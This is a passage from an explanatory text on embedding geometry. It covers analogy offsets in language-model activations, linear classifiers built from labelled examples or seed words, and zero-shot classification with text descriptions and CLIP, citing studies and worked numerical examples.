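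Feucht and colleagues then tried to remove information unrelated to meaning. A language model uses components called attention heads to copy information from one position in the text to another. They had earlier identified some heads that copy a word's meaning (concept heads) and others that copy its exact tokens (token heads). Each head applies a fixed matrix that determines what it copies. They added up the matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads, multiplied every word's activation by the sum and repeated the arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 80%. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as giving the model five examples and asking it for the answer.

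Because the combined matrix is linear, applying it to two activations and then subtracting gives the same vector as applying it to their difference. The improvement therefore comes from dropping or shrinking parts of the offset that vary from pair to pair. Feucht and colleagues also reduced the matrix from 4,096 dimensions to its 256 strongest without losing accuracy, so the useful information occupies a fairly small subspace.

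The best subspace depends on the relation. Token heads work better for changes in spelling. On questions such as "code is to coding as dance is to what?", Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy with the token heads' matrix and about 30% with the original activations. Noun plurals work in either subspace, but verb forms such as "searches" work only with token heads.

These scores come from an easier search than the one in BATS, because the only candidates were words in the same task. But those candidates included words from the question itself, and many of the wrong answers were such words.

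Some relations can't have a constant offset in any subspace. The relation between opposites runs both ways, so possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible, which is only possible if the offset is zero. In the relation that maps each word to its first letter, "remember" and "rabbit" both map to "r", so a constant offset would put the two words at the same point.

Some evidence suggests that language models use such offsets themselves. Feucht and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Merullo and colleagues, which found that later layers of GPT-2 Medium produce a vector that makes the model output "Warsaw" when added to the activation for "Poland".

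A model can produce good analogies even if its activations don't form neat parallelograms. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two offsets in each analogy and used it to predict people's ratings. The standardised regression coefficient was 0.19 with GloVe vectors, but 0.03 to 0.09 with activations for isolated words from four language models, even though these models had produced some of the analogies. Liu and colleagues used the activations as they were, so clearer parallelograms could exist in a subspace like the one Feucht and colleagues found.

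GloVe's offsets also become more consistent after a learned transformation. Liu and colleagues trained one on 123,454 analogies, leaving out the word pairs used for evaluation. The top candidate among 2.2 million words matched the human answer 4.8% of the time before the transformation and 9.8% after it. The correlation between the arithmetic's prediction and human ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24, which is still weak.

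### Sentence embeddings

A small edit to a sentence can also produce a recognisable offset. Barančíková and Bojar (2019), in *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces*, collected about 4,200 sentence pairs that differed by one of 60 simple edits, such as replacing "man" with "woman" or adding "sad". They subtracted the two embeddings in each pair and grouped the differences with a clustering algorithm, without using the edit labels.

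The V-measure of a set of clusters is 1 when each cluster contains all the examples of one type of edit and nothing else. Across seven embedding models, the clusters' V-measures ranged from 0.65 to 0.91, with an average of 0.75. Adding or multiplying the two embeddings instead of subtracting gave averages of about 0.25, so subtraction clearly captured some information about the edit.

The best model had been trained on data that included most of the test sentences. The second best, ELMo, scored 0.85, but its sentence embeddings were averages of its word embeddings. Replacing one word changes such an average by roughly the difference between the two words, so the score may be weak evidence about how sentences are represented. ELMo's embedding differences also failed to separate removing "two" from removing "three", and the differences for changes in word order or punctuation were scattered.

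Clustering is an easier test than solving analogies. It only requires offsets for the same edit to be more similar to one another than to offsets for other edits. Offsets can meet this requirement even when adding one of them to a new sentence's embedding doesn't lead to the correctly edited sentence.

### Measuring offsets directly

Comparing offsets directly is a simpler way to check whether they agree than searching for a word. It is also unaffected by shifts of the whole embedding space, since adding the same vector to every embedding changes the cosines between embeddings but not the offsets. Whitaker, Newman-Griffis and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of geometric properties of word embeddings on task performance*, found that such shifts affected tests of word similarity.

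Three measures are useful:

- The mean pairwise cosine is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of offsets.
- The cosine to the mean compares each offset with the average offset.
- The first component's share is the largest fraction of the offsets' total squared length that lies along a single line.

Each of the invented relations below has four offsets of length 1. The middle column comes from comparing each offset with the average of the other three.

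| Offsets | Mean pairwise cosine | Cosine to the mean of the others | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All point east | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Two point east, two north | 0.33 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Two point east, two west | −0.33 | −1 | 100% |

The last row shows that the first component isn't enough by itself, because it measures whether offsets lie along the same line but not which way they point. Software for principal component analysis can also give misleading results, because it normally subtracts the mean first, which removes the shared offset we are trying to measure.

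Leaving each offset out of the average it is compared with matters too. For n offsets of length 1 with a mean pairwise cosine of c, the average cosine to their own mean is

√(c + (1 − c)/n)

Five unrelated offsets at right angles to one another have c = 0, but their average cosine to their own mean is √(1/5) ≈ 0.45, which could look like moderate agreement. With fifty such offsets, that average is only 0.14.

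The formula also helps explain why 3CosAvg usually beats 3CosAdd. If c is 0.2, the offsets of two pairs have an average cosine of only 0.2, well below the 0.5 needed for the answer to rank above b. But with many examples, each offset has an average cosine of about 0.45 with the mean offset, because averaging cancels most of the differences between individual pairs.

Shuffling the pairs and measuring again can also show whether the similarity of the offsets depends on the correct pairing. Matching France with Tokyo and Japan with Paris doesn't change the average offset, since the averages of the countries and the capitals stay the same. If countries and capitals form two distant clusters, even the wrong pairs will have similar offsets. *Analogies minus analogy test* proposes one score for how similar the offsets are and another for whether the correct pairing makes them more similar. Similar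 offsets after shuffling don't matter for a classifier that separates capitals from countries, but they are a problem when the goal is to get from France to Paris specifically.

Consistent offsets can also capture the wrong property. Desai and Narendra (2026), in *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, studied this with images, such as healthy chest X-rays and copies edited to show signs of pneumonia. They subtracted the embeddings of the originals from those of the edited copies, then measured how well combinations of these differences could reproduce the weights of a classifier trained on real images of both classes. With CLIP embeddings, this measure correlated at 0.95 across five datasets with the F1 scores of networks trained on the edited images. The number of dimensions the differences occupied had almost no correlation with F1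 (−0.01). Five datasets are too few for a precise estimate, but the method suggests checking an offset by comparing it with a direction learned from real, labelled examples.

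## Building a classifier from labelled examples

An offset such as the one from countries to capitals comes from matched pairs. A classifier needs only two groups of labelled items, which don't have to correspond one to one. Someone who wants to find the complaints in a company's mail can label a few hundred letters and build a classifier in six steps:

1. Split the labelled letters into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set that stays untouched until the end.
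2. Choose an embedding model. The best one varies with the task, so it helps to compare two or three on the validation set.
3. Embed every letter with the same model and, if the model takes instructions, the same instructions.
4. Centre the embeddings by subtracting the training set's average. If some coordinates vary far more than others, also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.
5. Fit the weights on the training set.
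6. Set the threshold on the validation set.

New letters go through step 4 with the training set's average and standard deviations, not their own. If 90% of Monday's letters were complaints, subtracting Monday's average would move the complaints close to zero and make them look ordinary.

### Centring and scaling

The vectors from most embedding models share a large component. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found that the average of a model's static word vectors, taken over the whole vocabulary, is between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word's vector. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) found a similar shared vector in text embeddings by averaging the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. In the five models it studied most closely, each embedding had length 1 and the average had a length between 0.19 and 0.85.

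The mean vector that the embeddings share pushes cosine similarities towards 1. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine between two random texts equals the squared length of the mean vector. This average is about 0.04 for the model at the low end of Ren and colleagues' range and 0.72 for the one at the high end. A cosine of 0.7 would therefore indicate a close match in the first model but would be about average for random texts in the second.

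A few coordinates can distort cosines just as badly. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four language models from 2018 and 2019 with 768 coordinates per activation. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. When they dropped one coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer, the remaining 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines. The dominant coordinates had much less influence on the models' predictions than on the cosines, and they correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. Standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

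Centring matters less to a linear classifier than these results suggest. If μ is the mean vector, then

(x − μ)·w = x·w − μ·w

The last term is the same for every item, so a freely chosen threshold absorbs it. Like any offset, μ also cancels out of the difference of means. Mu and Viswanath say this cancellation is probably why removing the mean and a few dominant directions improved word-similarity scores by 1.7 points on average but analogy scores by only 0.4.

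Centring does matter when the next step compares angles or rescales vectors to length 1. On five models that Ren and colleagues tested, centring alone changed the average score over several hundred tasks by between −0.14 and +0.07 percentage points. Centring and then rescaling to length 1 raised it by 0.03 to 0.59 points, and the models with the longest mean vectors gained most. These gains are small, even though they deliberately added models with long mean vectors to their wider comparison of 38.

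Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σ_j changes the classifier itself. The difference of means on the rescaled data is equivalent to giving coordinate j of the original data the weight

(m₊ − m₋)_j / σ_j²

After rescaling, a coordinate that varied a hundred times as much as the others no longer dominates the score. But rescaling can go too far. Ren and colleagues also tried full whitening, which rotates the data and gives every direction equal variance, including the many directions that hardly vary. It lowered each of the five models' average scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

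### Three ways to fit the weights

The difference of means, w = m₊ − m₋, takes no account of how the coordinates vary within each group.

Linear discriminant analysis corrects for that variation:

w = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies inside a class and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The formula follows from assuming that both classes are Gaussian clouds with the same covariance. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at x is then

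x·Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋) − ½(m₊·Σ⁻¹m₊ − m₋·Σ⁻¹m₋)

The terms quadratic in x cancel, just as |x|² did in the derivation of the nearest-average rule. If the assumption holds and the classes are equally common, no classifier can be more accurate than this one with a threshold of zero on the log ratio. The direction is also the same if Σ is the covariance of all items, regardless of class, because pooling the classes only adds variance along m₊ − m₋. Someone with fifty labelled letters and fifty thousand unlabelled ones from the same source can therefore estimate the means from the labelled letters and the covariance from the unlabelled ones.

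Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It models the probability that x is positive as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + λ|w|²

The sum runs over the training items, and y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The first part is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct label. The second part, the penalty, discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. People fitted such models to embeddings before word2vec became popular. Chen, Perozzi and colleagues (2013), in *The Expressive Power of Word Embeddings*, trained one to separate positive from negative words. It gave "world-famous" a 99.85% chance of being positive, "resilient" 50.14% and "robbery" 0.58%.

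The three methods are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Suppose λ is so large that w stays near zero. Every item then gets about the same probability q, the share of positives in the training set, and the direction in which w can most reduce the first part of the loss is

Σ (y − q)x = n·q(1 − q)·(m₊ − m₋)

where n is the number of training items. Very strongly penalised logistic regression therefore gives the difference of means, up to length. Discriminant analysis does the same if we replace Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix, and make λ large. With a weak penalty, plenty of data and Gaussian classes, logistic regression instead approaches the discriminant direction. Choosing λ on the validation set thus amounts to choosing how far to trust the correlations in the training data.

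### When the correlations change

A two-dimensional example shows how much those correlations matter. The positive and negative classes are equally common and Gaussian, with means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) respectively. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

The difference of means is (2, 0), so a classifier that uses it scores items by their first coordinate alone. Each class average is one standard deviation from the boundary at zero, so 84.1% of a normally distributed class lies on the correct side.

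The inverse of Σ is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

with a semicolon separating the rows. Multiplying it by (2, 0) gives a vector in the direction (1, −0.8), so the score is x₁ − 0.8x₂. The class averages still score 1 and −1, but the variance of the score within a class is now

1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

The standard deviation is 0.6, which puts each average 1.67 standard deviations from the boundary, and accuracy rises to 95.2%.

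The improvement comes entirely from the second coordinate, even though its average is the same in both classes. For example, the first coordinate might rise with both praise and informal language, and the second with informal language alone. Subtracting most of the second from the first then removes the informality and leaves a cleaner measure of praise. A large weight on a coordinate therefore doesn't mean that its average differs between the classes.

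Now suppose the classifier meets new data in which the means and variances are the same but the correlation, r, is different. The variance of the discriminant score becomes 1.64 − 1.6r, which gives these accuracies:

| Correlation in the new data | Difference of means | Discriminant direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| −0.8 | 84.1% | 72.1% |

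The discriminant direction is better as long as the correlation stays above 0.4, half its original value. At a correlation of −0.8, subtracting the second coordinate adds noise instead of removing it.

If new items will come from the same source as the training items, and there are enough training items to estimate the correlations, discriminant analysis or logistic regression is usually the better choice. If the classifier will face other sources, topics or writing styles, the difference of means is a good default, and a few labelled items from the new source are enough for a rough comparison of the methods. But its reliability on new sources depends on the class means staying about the same. If the complaints in the training set were longer than the other letters, the difference of means would also reflect length, and the classifier would do worse on mail where complaints are short.

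### Setting the threshold

The midpoint between the averages is a good threshold when the classes are equally common and equally spread, and both kinds of error are equally serious. Training sets often contain equal numbers of each class even when positives are rare in practice. If only one letter in a hundred is a complaint, a logistic regression fitted on balanced data needs log(1/99) ≈ −4.6 added to b. This correction assumes that complaints and other letters each look the same as they did in training.

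Costs determine where to cut the corrected probabilities. Flagging a letter is worthwhile when

p(x) > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

so if missing a complaint is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.1. The probabilities have to be accurate for this to work, and a weakly penalised model trained on few examples tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A simpler method that avoids probabilities is to rank the validation letters by score and pick the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of the complaints.

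### How many examples it takes

Averages computed from a sample contain noise. If each of d coordinates has variance σ² within a class, the average of n examples misses the true mean by a squared distance of dσ²/n on average. A difference of means contains the errors of both averages, 2dσ²/n in total. Writing Δ for the true difference between the means, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is about

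|Δ| / √(|Δ|² + 2dσ²/n)

Take two classes whose means are 4 apart, with independent coordinates of variance 1. The true direction classifies 97.7% of items correctly. The estimated direction, with the threshold in the best position, does about this well:

| Examples per class | 100 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 70.7% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 97.0% |

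Ten times as many dimensions require ten times as many examples for the same accuracy.

Covariances are harder to estimate than means. With 1,000 dimensions, Σ has 500,500 distinct entries, and if there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. With that few examples, logistic regression without a penalty can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Both methods therefore need regularisation when labels are scarce.

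Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a more detailed theory of the difference of means. They wanted to explain how people learn a new visual concept from a handful of pictures, and proposed that a single neuron could do it by weighting its inputs by the difference between two averages. With m training examples per class, the predicted error rate on items from class a is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio

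SNR = ½ (S + B/m) / √(1/(D·m) + O_b/m + O_a)

These are the dominant terms of a longer expression, and each has a geometric meaning:

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the two class means divided by R_a², the average squared distance of class a's items from their own mean.
- B, the bias, is R_b²/R_a² − 1. It is negative when class a is more spread out than class b, which raises the error rate on class a and lowers it on class b.
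- D, the dimension, is the effective number of directions in which class a varies. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances along its principal axes, D = (Σv)²/Σv². Equal variance along ten axes gives 10, and nearly all the variance along one axis gives a value close to 1.
- O_a, the signal–noise overlap, is S times the share of class a's variance that lies along the line between the means. O_b is the corresponding quantity for class b.

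More examples shrink every term divided by m, but they don't shrink O_a. In the two-dimensional example, S is 2 and O_a is 1, so the ratio levels off at 1 and the accuracy at 84.1%. Discriminant analysis exceeds this limit by tilting the direction away from the overlap.

Extra dimensions reduce the error if they spread existing variation over more directions, but increase it if they only add noise. This formula holds the total spread fixed, so a higher dimension reduces the error. In the table above, each extra coordinate adds its own noise, which increases R_a² and shrinks the signal.

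Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, an image network trained on 1,000 categories, using photographs from 1,000 other categories. Averaged over all pairs of new categories, the difference of means was 92.0% accurate with one example of each and 98.6% with five. With five examples, the same method reached about 56% on an untrained copy of the network and 66% on raw pixels, so nearly all the success comes from training. The predicted error rates closely matched the measured ones. They also matched for recordings from 168 neurons in macaque visual cortex, where accuracy on pairs drawn from 64 objects was 84% with five examples.

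Average accuracy over all pairs is high partly because two random categories, such as gulls and pizzas, are easy to tell apart. The classifier can do much worse on similar categories. With one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, it recognised 87% of the gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. According to the theory, the bias term causes this kind of imbalance. A better threshold would fix much of it, but setting one requires knowing how widely each class spreads, which can't be estimated from a single example.

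Sorscher and colleagues also compared the difference of means with a max-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The two were about equally accurate up to roughly eight examples per class, and the max-margin classifier was more accurate beyond that. This suggests that a more complicated method helps little when there are only a handful of examples, though the crossover will come at a different point for other embeddings.

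Later studies have used the same quantities to explain why some representations are easier to classify than others. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that accuracy varied between regions of the human visual cortex because of the signal, whereas it varied between most layers of artificial networks because of the dimension. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applied the theory to networks that had to generalise to unfamiliar rules relating images. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) extended the study of class averages to audio and language models. It traced most errors of the nearest-average rule to a small part of the activations that is aligned with the averages. Breaking that alignment while preserving the rest of the geometry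 removed nearly all of those errors.

### A hundred labels against GPT-4

Pairs of photographs are a fairly easy test. In *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) compared penalised logistic regression with GPT-4 on 17 sentence-classification tasks, including sentiment in financial news, irony in tweets, spam and the topics of legal questions. Each task had two to four classes. GPT-4 received each sentence and a question about it, but no examples.

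The regression used activations from Llama 2 7B, an open model, in a ready-made compressed version that runs on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory. Buckmann and Hill placed each sentence inside a prompt, such as "Is this tweet ironic? Answer with Yes or No", and took the 4,096 numbers in the last layer at the point where the model was about to answer. For each training-set size, they repeated the experiment 50 times with different random samples, always testing on sentences outside the training set. The table gives accuracy on nine of the tasks, with the total number of labelled examples across all classes:

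| Task | 10 examples | 100 examples | 400 examples | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on atheism | 67% | 77% | 82% | 47% |
| Clickbait | 86% | 97% | 99% | 72% |
| Irony | 70% | 82% | 86% | 73% |
| Financial phrases | 72% | 81% | 84% | 82% |
| Spam | 69% | 90% | 93% | 92% |
| Film reviews | 85% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Stance on feminism | 59% | 68% | 72% | 75% |
| Legal questions about crime | 75% | 83% | 85% | 90% |
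| Central-bank statements | 46% | 58% | 63% | 67% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 69% | 80% | 83% | 77% |

With 100 examples, the regression had a higher average score than GPT-4 but beat it on only six of the 17 tasks. It won several of those by a wide margin, and without the atheism and clickbait tasks GPT-4 would have been slightly ahead on average. The regression was within three points of GPT-4 on eight of the eleven tasks it lost. With more examples, it overtook GPT-4 on 13 tasks, and on nine of those it needed no more than 75 examples per class.

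The four tasks on which the classifier never caught up are film reviews, stance on feminism, legal questions about crime, and central-bank statements. The last task is to decide whether a statement favours tighter or looser monetary policy. Its annotators worked from a detailed guide covering eight topics, from energy prices to the money supply, and a few hundred sentences may be too few to cover so many cases. GPT-4 may have scored only 47% on atheism because it was given a bare question, without labelled examples to show how the annotators separated the three classes.

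Llama 2's own answers to the same questions were right 62% of the time on average, 18 percentage points below the regression trained on its activations with 100 examples. Choosing between "Yes" and "No" is also a linear classification, because the choice depends on the dot product of the last activation with the difference between the two words' output vectors. Buckmann and Hill first tried adjusting only how the answer words' scores determined the class. This helped on several tasks, but using all 4,096 coordinates of the activation helped more, so the activations contained information about the class that the model did not use in its answers.

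In the two tasks where Buckmann and Hill varied the prompt's wording, leaving out the instructions lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points with small training sets, while rewording complete instructions changed it by only about 5. With 100 examples, Llama 2 averaged 80%, compared with 75% and 73% for two ordinary text-embedding models, OpenAI's ada-002 and the open model bge-large. The embedding models did much worse than Llama 2 on irony, at 59% against 82%, but better on legal questions about money, at 86% and 84% against 80%. A Llama 2 model almost twice the size was no better than the smaller one.

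The regression works with a hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions, even though the calculation in the previous subsection implies that it should need far more. Buckmann and Hill calculate that with seven examples in each of two classes, chance alone would produce about two coordinates that separate the classes perfectly. The regression works despite this because the coordinates are strongly correlated. In a typical task, ten directions accounted for 63% of the variance, and accuracy often peaked with 30 to 50 directions. The penalty also limits the influence of directions that barely vary, since those need large weights to affect the score. Rescaling the directions to equal variance removed this protection, and accuracy then fell sooner and further as more directions were added. Whitening hurt Ren and colleagues' models in a similar way.

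Buckmann and Hill argue that the regression's need for labelled examples is less of a disadvantage than it appears, because GPT-4 users also need them to measure its accuracy. Even if they test GPT-4 on 100 examples and it gets 75% right, the 95% confidence interval is 18 points wide. Buckmann and Hill therefore gave both methods the same small sample. They used it to evaluate GPT-4, and to both train and evaluate the regression by cross-validation, in which each example is scored by a model trained without it. With samples of up to 400, GPT-4 was clearly better at some sample size on three tasks, and the regression was clearly better at the largest sample size on seven.

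Those labels could also go into the prompt as worked examples. Buckmann and Hill tried this with Llama 2 on six tasks, using two to five examples per class. It consistently beat a regression trained on the same number of examples on only two of the six tasks. The examples also make every prompt longer, which matters when there are many texts to classify.

The GPT-4 results date from late 2023, and Llama 2 is from the same year. Newer language models would probably score higher on these tasks, and newer small models might also provide better activations, so the margins in the table are weak evidence about today's systems. Buckmann and Hill do cite a 2025 study by Vajjala and Shimangaud that also found strong results from a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. A practical way to choose between the two methods for a new task is to label about a hundred examples and test both on them.

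## Building a classifier from words or descriptions alone

Sometimes no labeled examples are available. Nobody can ask Americans of the 1920s how upper-class they found opera, and a photo archive may need sorting into new classes that nobody has labeled yet. In both cases, words can define the two ends of a direction in the embedding space.

### Axes from seed words

The simplest axis is the difference between the embeddings of two opposite words. Subtracting "small" from "large" gives a scale for size, and the dot product of "horse" with that vector estimates how big horses are. Any one pair also carries other associations ("large" often describes shirts and majorities), so researchers usually average the differences from several pairs.

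Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested such axes against human judgement. They used 52 sensible combinations of nine categories, including animals, cities, sports and first names, and 17 features, including size, danger, cost and gender. They excluded combinations such as first names and temperature. Each end of a feature had several seed words. For size, they averaged the nine pairwise differences between the GloVe vectors for "large", "big" and "huge" and those for "small", "little" and "tiny". For each combination, 25 people rated the same items on a sliding scale.

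The median correlation between axis and ratings was 0.47 across combinations of category and property, and the middle half fell between 0.21 and 0.65. In the median combination, the axis ordered two items as people did 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was highest for names by gender, at 0.94. It was −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by indoor or outdoor work, so those axes were useless. The gender and danger axes worked for every category they were tested on, but the intelligence axis worked only for some.

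Disagreement among the raters explains little of this. Their average ratings were very reliable (median 0.94 when Grand and colleagues split the raters in half and compared the halves), and reliability was only weakly related to how well the axis did. Grand and colleagues suggest instead that people rarely write about some kinds of knowledge, or do so in words that vary too much from writer to writer.

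The axes also ranked extreme items better than middling ones. Among the 32 combinations with statistically significant results, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. Part of this drop arose because people also agreed slightly less about the remaining items. Even so, the correlation for middling items is likely to be below 0.61.

A scale needs words for both ends. When Grand and colleagues projected items on "large, big, huge" alone, or on the opposite end alone, the median correlation fell to 0.06. The vectors for "big" and "small" have much in common, partly because both words are common adjectives for physical things, and subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share. Searching for texts close to "dangerous" is therefore a poor substitute for a danger scale.

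### Measuring cultural associations

Sociologists use the same construction to study what a society associates with class, gender or race. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, from steak to opera, on scales such as "very working class" to "very upper class". They then projected the 59 words on axes built from pairs like rich − poor and man − woman. In the version published in 2019, Kozlowski et al. report these correlations between the ratings and the projections:

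| Training text and method | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, word2vec | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages, GloVe | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Books from 2000–2012, word2vec | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

The gender axis does well in every embedding, while the race axis depends heavily on the training text. An axis also needs real differences to measure. The 2018 version reports how often the Google News axis correctly orders pairs of items that people rated as significantly different. For race, it orders 100% of these pairs correctly among first names but 51.8% among items of clothing, whose average ratings hardly varied (a standard deviation of 4.7 points out of 100, against 32.5 for names).

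The method's main attraction is that it works on text from the past. Kozlowski et al. trained vectors on books from the 1950s and compared them with a 1958 survey in which 30 students had rated hundreds of words on 20 scales. The two correlated positively on all 20 scales, and the correlation was above 0.60 on six, including kind–cruel and good–bad. The weaker correlations tended to be on scales like rounded–angular, where the students had rated most words near the middle.

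Two axes can also be compared by the cosine between them. In books from the start of the twentieth century, the affluence axis had its highest cosines with the axes for cultivation and status. It also leaned slightly towards the feminine end of the gender axis, even though men controlled more of the wealth. These axes measure associations in text, which can be factually wrong. Kozlowski and colleagues found that techno fell towards the white end of the race scale in both their survey and the Google News vectors, although historians trace the music partly to Black artists in 1980s Detroit.

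Axes like these account for little of the variance in an embedding. In the Google News vectors, the gender axis accounts for 0.57%, compared with an average of 0.33% for a random direction in 300 dimensions and 3.65% for the strongest direction. If an axis tilts slightly towards one of the stronger directions, that direction can therefore outweigh the intended meaning. Taylor and Stoltz's *Concept Class Analysis* uses such axes to group documents that share a cultural outlook, without hand-coding, so it carries the same risk.

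### How much the seed words matter

Seed words that look interchangeable often give different directions. The 2018 version of *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues) compared each of a feature's nine differences with the average of the other eight, and the mean cosine was only 0.53. Even this overstates the agreement, because each difference, such as large − small, shares a word with four of the other eight. Differences from separate features had a mean cosine of about 0.10, so a feature's seed pairs do have a signal in common, but most of any one pair's difference is unrelated to that signal.

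How the words are paired is less important. Kozlowski et al. found that replacing rich − poor with rich − impoverished had a minimal effect. Re-pairing the same words changes nothing, because an average difference depends only on the averages of the two groups. The choice and number of words matter more. Results from 10 pairs and from 40 did not differ substantially, but axes with fewer pairs were less robust.

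The race axis shows the problem with a short, ambiguous word list. Converting the book corpus to lower case cut the usable pairs from seven to five, and in lower case "black" and "white" are mostly colours. Kozlowski et al. blame the correlation of 0.27 on this and on the large share of technical books, and they left race out of their historical analysis. The list made some difference even in the Google News vectors, where the correlation was 0.70 with the six pairs in the paper's 2018 version and 0.75 with the seven in the published version.

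Comparisons over time are also harder because seed words go in and out of use. "Penurious" appears only in the early decades and "underprivileged" only in the late ones. Kozlowski et al. drop any pair that is missing from a decade, so part of an apparent change in culture could come from a change in the seed list. To measure uncertainty, they split the text into 20 parts, train separate vectors on each and compare the results. This shows how much the results depend on the sample of text, but not how much they depend on the choice of seeds. Rebuilding the axis from random halves of the seed list would be a simple way to check that.

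An axis's agreement with a survey can also depend on wording the two share. Grand and colleagues labelled the ends of the raters' scale with the same words they used as seeds, such as "dangerous, deadly, or threatening". The correlations therefore measure how well the axis captures danger in that sense. An insurer who defines danger differently would need different seeds.

### Classifying text by description

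With a model that embeds whole texts, the seeds can be sentences. Willison's *Getting creative with embeddings* describes how Amelia Wattenberger scored sentences as concrete or abstract. She generated several examples of each kind, averaged their embeddings and checked where a new sentence fell between the two averages. This is a difference of means that uses generated examples instead of collected ones.

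An even simpler method uses one description per class. If a is the embedding of "this review is positive" and b is the embedding of "this review is negative", both of length 1, a review with embedding x is classified as positive when x·(a − b) > 0. This is the nearest-average rule with a threshold of zero. The wording of the two descriptions fixes both the weights and the threshold, which we could adjust if we had labelled examples.

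In *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026) classified texts from seven collections of developers' and users' writing, including code review comments, app reviews and Stack Overflow posts. They embedded each text and each label, then chose the label with the highest cosine similarity to the text. With labels written by experts, the best set-ups reached macro-F1 scores (the average of the per-class F1 scores) comparable to those of models fine-tuned on labelled data. Many errors came from texts on which the annotators' judgement was subjective, or from statements of fact that imply an opinion, such as a report that an app crashes on opening.

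That result is encouraging, but it slightly overstates how well the method would do without labelled data. Alfayez and Binkhonain compared twelve embedding models and several sets of labels, and they needed labelled data to find out which did best, so someone without any would have to guess.

Descriptions also fail when a text only implies its class. *Retrieval Augmented Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Abdullahi, Singh and Eickhoff, 2024) gives the example "Sam Altman to discuss possible collaboration with Anthropic". This headline belongs under technology, but only the names indicate that, so a model that hasn't learned the names can't use them to classify it. The paper's method, QZero, searches 5.85 million Wikipedia articles for the headline, collects the categories of the 50 best matches, and embeds those categories instead of the headline. This improved OpenAI's largest embedding model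 by at least 5% on news topics and 3% on medical ones, and it brought the performance of small word-vector models close to that of much larger models. The method suits topic classification but would probably ruin a sentiment classifier, since the categories describe Altman and Anthropic but not what the headline reports about them.

### Sorting images with CLIP

CLIP can classify images without any example images. Training on 400 million captioned images from the internet raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its caption, relative to the mismatched pairs in the same batch. CLIP can then sort photographs of pets by embedding prompts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and assigning each photograph to the prompt with the highest cosine similarity. The text network's embeddings of the prompts are in effect the weights of a linear classifier for images.

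Wording affects accuracy, so OpenAI averaged over many templates, such as "a blurry photo of a dog" and "a drawing of a dog", and rescaled each class's average to length 1. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, averaging 80 templates raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single template. If a template only added the same vector to every class, that vector would cancel in a − b and averaging would not help. The gain must therefore come mostly from interactions between template and class. For instance, "a drawing of a crane" suggests the machine more than the bird.

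The threshold of zero is often wrong, partly because images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space. An image is often closer to an unrelated image than to its own caption. Liang and colleagues described this gap in 2022 and traced it to the two networks' random starting points, which training does not bring together. The average text embedding cancels in a − b, but the average image embedding, μ, adds the same amount, μ·(a − b), to every image's score. This favours whichever prompt lies nearer to images in general. Fitting the threshold, instead of fixing it at zero, would correct for this.

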